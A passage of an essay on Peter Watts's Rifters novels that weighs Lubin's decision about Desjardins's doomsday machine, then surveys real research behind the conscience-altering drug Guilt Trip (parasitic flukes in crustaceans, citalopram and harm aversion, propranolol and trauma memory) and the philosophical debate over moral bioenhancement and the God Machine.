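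Lubin explains afterwards that he thought the bigger threat was a bluff. Desjardins destroyed Atlantis to make that threat believable, but carrying it out after his own death could gain him nothing. An automatic device would carry it out anyway, so Lubin adds that building one would take a great deal of time and effort, and a convincing fake would protect Desjardins just as well. This is a good argument about what a selfish man would do, but it isn't proof, and Lubin admits that Desjardins could have built the real thing.

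The stakes make Lubin's decision to kill Desjardins look worse. Suppose that killing him that night saves twelve million people, a figure Clarke makes up, and that a real doomsday machine would kill two billion. The bet is then worth making only if the chance that the machine is real is below about 0.6 per cent. Leaving Desjardins alive was also dangerous, which might raise that limit somewhat, but nothing Lubin says suggests he was nearly that certain the machine wasn't real. This is a very odd decision for a man who claims to minimise risk. When Clarke presses him, he falls back on saying that he knew how Desjardins felt, because "we were both off the leash". She wonders whether he is a little disappointed that the world didn't end.

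Another of Lubin's reasons is that Desjardins wasn't vindictive. Most people want to hurt whoever has hurt them, even when it harms them too, and someone who felt that way could build a machine to avenge his own death. Lubin wonders whether Spartacus had removed that desire from Desjardins. Watts says in his notes that he likes to think so, and that Desjardins may have been more civilised than the readers in this one respect.

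The evidence for this idea is mixed. Nothing in Jovellanos's letter connects the guilt receptors with revenge, and ordinary selfishness would explain the fake machine just as well. Desjardins did sound vengeful when he stood at the mirror blaming Jovellanos, but Spartacus hadn't finished its work by then. Five years later, the dead woman on his roof shares Jovellanos's first name, Alice, and he can't remember whether he chose her for that. Clarke has no such doubts about herself and tells Lubin that she would have set the thing off in Desjardins's place.

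## Changing a conscience with drugs, in research and philosophy (2001–2026)

In the notes to *βehemoth*, Watts says that unless one believes in a divine spark, there is "really no alternative to the mechanistic view of human nature". The trilogy extends this view to all life, treating it as code that can run in cells or in software. But even if a personality is nothing but chemistry, it doesn't follow that a drug can make one chosen change to it.

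The findings Watts cites are narrower than his premise. To explain one character's violence, he points to a 2002 study by Avshalom Caspi and colleagues, who followed a group of New Zealand boys into adulthood. Some had a gene variant that produces little of an enzyme that breaks down neurotransmitters. Boys with the variant who had also been maltreated were more likely to become violent, but the variant made little difference without maltreatment.

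Watts also says that recent research supports his idea that false memories of abuse change the brain as real ones do. He cites two papers. In one, Daniel Offer and colleagues (2000) asked men of about 48 to describe their adolescence and compared their answers with what they had said at 14. The two sets of answers matched about as often as chance would predict. This is good evidence that memories change over time, but it doesn't show what a false memory does to the brain.

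Jovellanos's attack on guilt comes from a 2001 brain-imaging study by Joshua Greene and colleagues. Volunteers judged dilemmas like the runaway train, and brain areas linked to emotion were more active when the dilemma involved harming someone up close. Watts concludes that moral reasoning is "not reasonable at all", which goes well beyond what the scans show, since a person can feel horror at pushing a man under a train and still be right not to push him.

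In John Knych's interview *Peter Watts*, Watts says that a novelist can find a respectable paper to support almost anything, and that his long reference lists mostly protect him from nitpickers. He wants to suppose that something is true and see where it leads. So his references alone don't show how much of Guilt Trip the real research would support.

### A fluke in a crustacean's brain

Watts's remark about a parasite that disturbs its host's serotonin neurons refers to a 2003 study by Simone Helluy and Frédéric Thomas. The parasite is a fluke, *Microphallus papillorobustus*, which has to get from a small shrimp-like crustacean into a bird. Its larva settles in the crustacean's brain. When disturbed, an infected crustacean swims up towards the light, where birds can easily catch it. Helluy and Thomas stained the brains for serotonin and found 62 per cent less staining in the visual centres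 of infected animals, but no significant loss in the centres for smell.

Helluy and Thomas (2010), in *Parasitic manipulation and neuroinflammation*, looked for the cause. They knocked on the side of an aquarium and sorted the animals by whether they swam up. In their largest sample, all 55 swimmers had a fully developed larva in the brain. Of the 60 normal animals, 38 per cent also had larvae, but many of these were young or dead. In eight swimmers with a single larva, an enzyme that makes nitric oxide, a sign of inflammation, was on average about a third more abundant on the infected side of the brain. The results varied a lot among the eight, but they suggest that the fluke acts partly through the host's immune response.

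Serotonin can also change this behaviour without a parasite. *Modulatory effects of the serotonergic and histaminergic systems on reaction to light* reports that a dose of serotonin makes *Gammarus pulex*, a related species that normally avoids light, seek it for a while. This is probably the best support for Watts's guess, since one simple chemical turns an aversion into an attraction.

But an attraction to light is very different from a goal. A host that wanted to be eaten by a duck would presumably approach ducks. In *Non-Specific Manipulation of Gammarid Behaviour by P. minutus Parasite Enhances Their Predation*, crustaceans with a different parasite avoided the smell of mallards as much as healthy ones did, but mallards still ate more of the infected ones. In *Infection with an acanthocephalan helminth reduces anxiety-like behaviour in crustacean host*, Cozzarolo and Perrot-Minnot (2022)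 found that healthy crustaceans hid more after electric shocks, but those infected with yet another parasite didn't. A parasite can benefit from removing a fear without giving its host any idea of what the parasite needs.

A reflex works for the fluke because the birds are always overhead. CSIRA needs Desjardins to burn one block today and protect a similar one tomorrow, and he couldn't tell them apart by a fixed reflex.

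Watts later invented a seizure with a much simpler trigger. He tells Knych that the vampires in *Blindsight*, his 2006 novel, avoid crosses because of a fault in their vision. Some cells in the visual system respond only to vertical lines and others only to horizontal ones, and when both sets fire together in a vampire, they cause a grand mal seizure. Although the fault is fictional, real visual systems do contain such cells. Neuroscientists have found no comparable cells for disloyalty, so the designers of Guilt Trip would first have to work out what a betrayal looks like in the brain.

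### Citalopram and the price of a shock

Experiments on people come closer to changing a conscience. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers (24, according to NEJM Clinician) citalopram, a common antidepressant that keeps serotonin active for longer between nerve cells. Each volunteer also took a placebo and atomoxetine, which acts on a different neurotransmitter, and nobody knew at the time which was which.

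Citalopram made the volunteers less willing to approve of harming one person to save many others, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid, as in the pushing version of the runaway-train puzzle. Siegel and Crockett (2013) report in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* that nearly all the change came from volunteers who scored high on a test of empathy.

CSIRA would want roughly the opposite. Citalopram might make a 'lawbreaker hesitate to burn a block that really was infected, and the most sympathetic operatives would probably hesitate most. (Then again, sending a command from a desk may be more like throwing a switch than pushing a man, in which case the drug might not affect him at all.)

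People don't always do what they say they would, so the next experiment used real pain. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, gave 89 volunteers either 30 milligrams of citalopram or a placebo. Each volunteer then made 172 choices between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer. The volunteer always got the money, but the shocks went sometimes to the volunteer and sometimes to an anonymous stranger. At the end, a computer picked one of the choices and carried it out.

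The researchers fitted an equation to each person's choices. Without its correction for people's extra dislike of losses, it reads:

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Here ΔV is how much the person values switching from the default option to the alternative, Δm is the extra money, and Δs is the number of extra shocks. The number κ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the person minds the shocks. Someone with a κ of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a profit. A person is indifferent when ΔV is zero, which happens at a price of κ/(1 − κ) per shock. This price climbs steeply as κ approaches 1.

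Volunteers on the placebo were willing to give up the equivalent of 44 pence per shock to spare a stranger, and 35 pence to spare themselves. Citalopram raised these amounts to 73 and 60 pence. Over the whole experiment, volunteers on the drug gave strangers an average of 35 fewer shocks than those on the placebo did, and themselves 30 fewer.

The equation has terms for money and pain but none for loyalty to a person or a cause. Citalopram also raised the price the volunteers put on their own pain about as much as the price they put on a stranger's, so it seems to have made them more averse to harm in general. If it affected Desjardins as it affected the average volunteer, a developer bribing him to burn a healthy block would have to offer about two-thirds more. Guilt Trip is supposed to make any such bribe useless while leaving him perfectly willing to burn an infected block.

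Levodopa, which raises dopamine, had an effect a little closer to a change in whom people care about. In a companion experiment with 86 volunteers, those on a placebo minded a stranger's pain more than their own, while those on levodopa did not clearly do so. The levodopa group gave the stranger about ten more shocks on average than the placebo group. The effect was modest and the stranger was anonymous, so the result is weak evidence about allegiance.

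The citalopram results are also open to some doubt. Crockett led both experiments, which used different tasks, so the second supports the first but is not an independent replication. According to *Serotonin depletion amplifies distinct human social emotions*, a single dose of this kind of drug can lower serotonin in some parts of the brain, although researchers usually assume it has the opposite effect. However, lighter volunteers in the 2015 experiment, who received more citalopram for their weight, showed larger effects, as expected if the drug was responsible.

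The 2010 volunteers also played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Refusing an unfair offer costs money but punishes the person who made it. The volunteers refused fewer unfair offers on citalopram, and Siegel and Crockett report that lowering people's serotonin had the opposite effect.

In the experiments, people who became more averse to harm also became less inclined to punish, which casts doubt on Watts's hope that Spartacus removed Desjardins's desire for revenge along with his conscience. If Spartacus had the opposite effect on the same system, Desjardins should have become more vengeful, and he might well have built a real doomsday machine.

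### The anti-remorse pill

Absolution has a closer real counterpart in propranolol, a heart drug that blocks some effects of adrenaline. Stress hormones help strengthen the memory of a frightening event, so a patient who takes propranolol soon afterwards might remember it with less fear.

*The Guilt-Free Soldier*, the 2003 Village Voice article that Watts cites, described an early trial at Harvard with survivors of car accidents. It also imagined a soldier who fires on an enemy camped among human shields and then takes pills for two weeks to escape the remorse. The theory linking the two was that guilt follows much the same pathways in the brain as fear, so a drug against one might work against the other.

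The trials tested the part about fear, with mixed results. In 2002 Roger Pitman and colleagues reported on 41 emergency patients. Three months later, those who had taken propranolol had weaker physical reactions to an account of what had happened to them, but the drug hadn't clearly reduced the number who developed post-traumatic stress disorder. In a similar trial in 2012, Elizabeth Hoge and colleagues gave a higher dose and found no clear benefit.

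Other researchers tried propranolol on old memories. The brain may have to store a memory again after recalling it, and they hoped the drug would weaken the memory at that point. In a 2018 trial by Alain Brunet and colleagues, 60 patients took propranolol or a placebo before recalling their trauma, once a week for six weeks, and the propranolol group improved more. Pierre Roullet and colleagues tried much the same treatment on 66 patients in 2021. Both groups improved, but the drug made no clear difference overall.

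None of these four trials was designed to measure guilt. They scored the symptoms of the disorder as a whole, on scales that may include a question about guilt or self-blame among many others. Most of the patients had also suffered something terrible, whereas a proper test of Absolution would need people who had done something terrible, such as soldiers with moral injury. Psychologists now use that term for guilt or shame so severe that it stops someone living normally. Researchers would have to ask these people whether they still thought the act was wrong, as well as how badly they felt about it.

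Barry Romo, a Vietnam veteran who opposes the pill, tells The Village Voice that it would be dangerous even if it didn't work, because a young soldier might believe it did. Edmund Howe, a psychiatrist at the US military's medical school, worries in the same article that soldiers would then need less of a reason to kill. Their point also applies to Absolution, since a 'lawbreaker who knows he can get relief later may decide differently before he has taken any.

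Pitman replies that nobody would refuse soldiers a bulletproof garment to keep war dangerous, and that there are "mental bullets" too. That seems right for a soldier who did nothing wrong and can't sleep. But guilt sometimes affects what a soldier learns from a battle, while a bulletproof vest doesn't. Chatham House similarly says of propranolol that soldiers need their emotions to learn from experience. If Desjardins burns a healthy block because of a faulty sensor, a few nights of guilt might make him check the sensor next time.

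### The freedom to do wrong

In December 2004, when a critic's survey of the trilogy left out free will, Watts remarked in *No Moods, Ads, or Cutesy Fucking Icons* that he liked to think of free will as a major part of the subtext. A few years later, philosophers began to argue about something very like Guilt Trip. In 2008 Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu warned that science was making it easier for a few people to kill millions, and proposed looking for biological ways to improve people's morals.

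The citalopram results gave them a possible example, but the philosophers John Harris and Sarah Chan thought the drug might make people morally worse. As *Normal Human Variation* recounts, they pointed to Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who overpowered a terrorist on Flight 253 while others stayed in their seats, and asked whether he would have done that if a drug had made him averse to harming people. The reply is that the experiment concerned harm to innocent people, in dilemmas where opinions differ, whereas nearly everyone agrees that Schuringa was right and that the other passengers were just afraid. That reply is fair but limited, and the later experiment with shocks doesn't settle the matter either, since the stranger there was also innocent.

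Harris set out a more general objection in 2011. He took from Milton's *Paradise Lost* the idea that people must be free to fall. If someone can't do wrong, Harris argued, doing right is no longer a choice and has no virtue. He preferred to improve people through education and better reasoning, which leave the choice to them.

Savulescu and Persson answered him in 2012 with a thought experiment about the God Machine, a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts. It ignores small wrongs such as minor lies, but when someone is about to commit murder, it changes his intention without his noticing.

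They argued that most people would lose nothing, because a person who never tries to murder anyone still acts for his own reasons. A would-be murderer would lose some freedom, but they thought his victim's life mattered more. If people chose to be connected to the machine, they would be using their freedom to bind themselves, much as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely.

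On Harris's view, Desjardins deserves no credit for refusing a bribe while he has Guilt Trip in his brain, because he couldn't have accepted it. Savulescu and Persson's argument gives him a better defence. If he refuses because the offer disgusts him, the drug never acts, and he seems as honest as a man who never had it. But he knows that accepting would cause a seizure, and almost anyone would refuse a bribe for that reason, so neither his employers nor, perhaps, Desjardins himself can tell from his refusal whether he is honest. Better reasoning, the remedy Harris prefers, would at least help with the faulty sensor, where it might save the block and the drug does nothing.

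The God Machine also has a different purpose, which is to prevent the killing of innocent people. The thousand residents of an infected block are innocent, so the machine would stop Desjardins from doing his job unless it weighed lives as CSIRA does. Guilt Trip lets him kill the residents as long as he is loyal, so Savulescu and Persson could defend their machine and still reject the drug.

Robert Sparrow raised a problem in 2014 that applies to both. He argued that the real danger to freedom is the power enhancers have over everyone else. He relied on Philip Pettit's account of freedom, on which a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could interfere whenever he liked. On this account, the God Machine makes people unfree even if it never has to act.

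Sparrow's objection applies more strongly to Guilt Trip than to the God Machine, because nearly everybody agrees that murder is wrong, while CSIRA's masters could change their ranking of whose lives are more valuable whenever they liked. The drug would then make a dutiful operative follow the new ranking.

Consent doesn't solve this. Desjardins was afraid of himself and might well have agreed to take the drug, but Ulysses's consent was different because he knew what he was agreeing to. He told his crew in advance which of his orders to ignore, and they couldn't choose a new destination while he was tied up.
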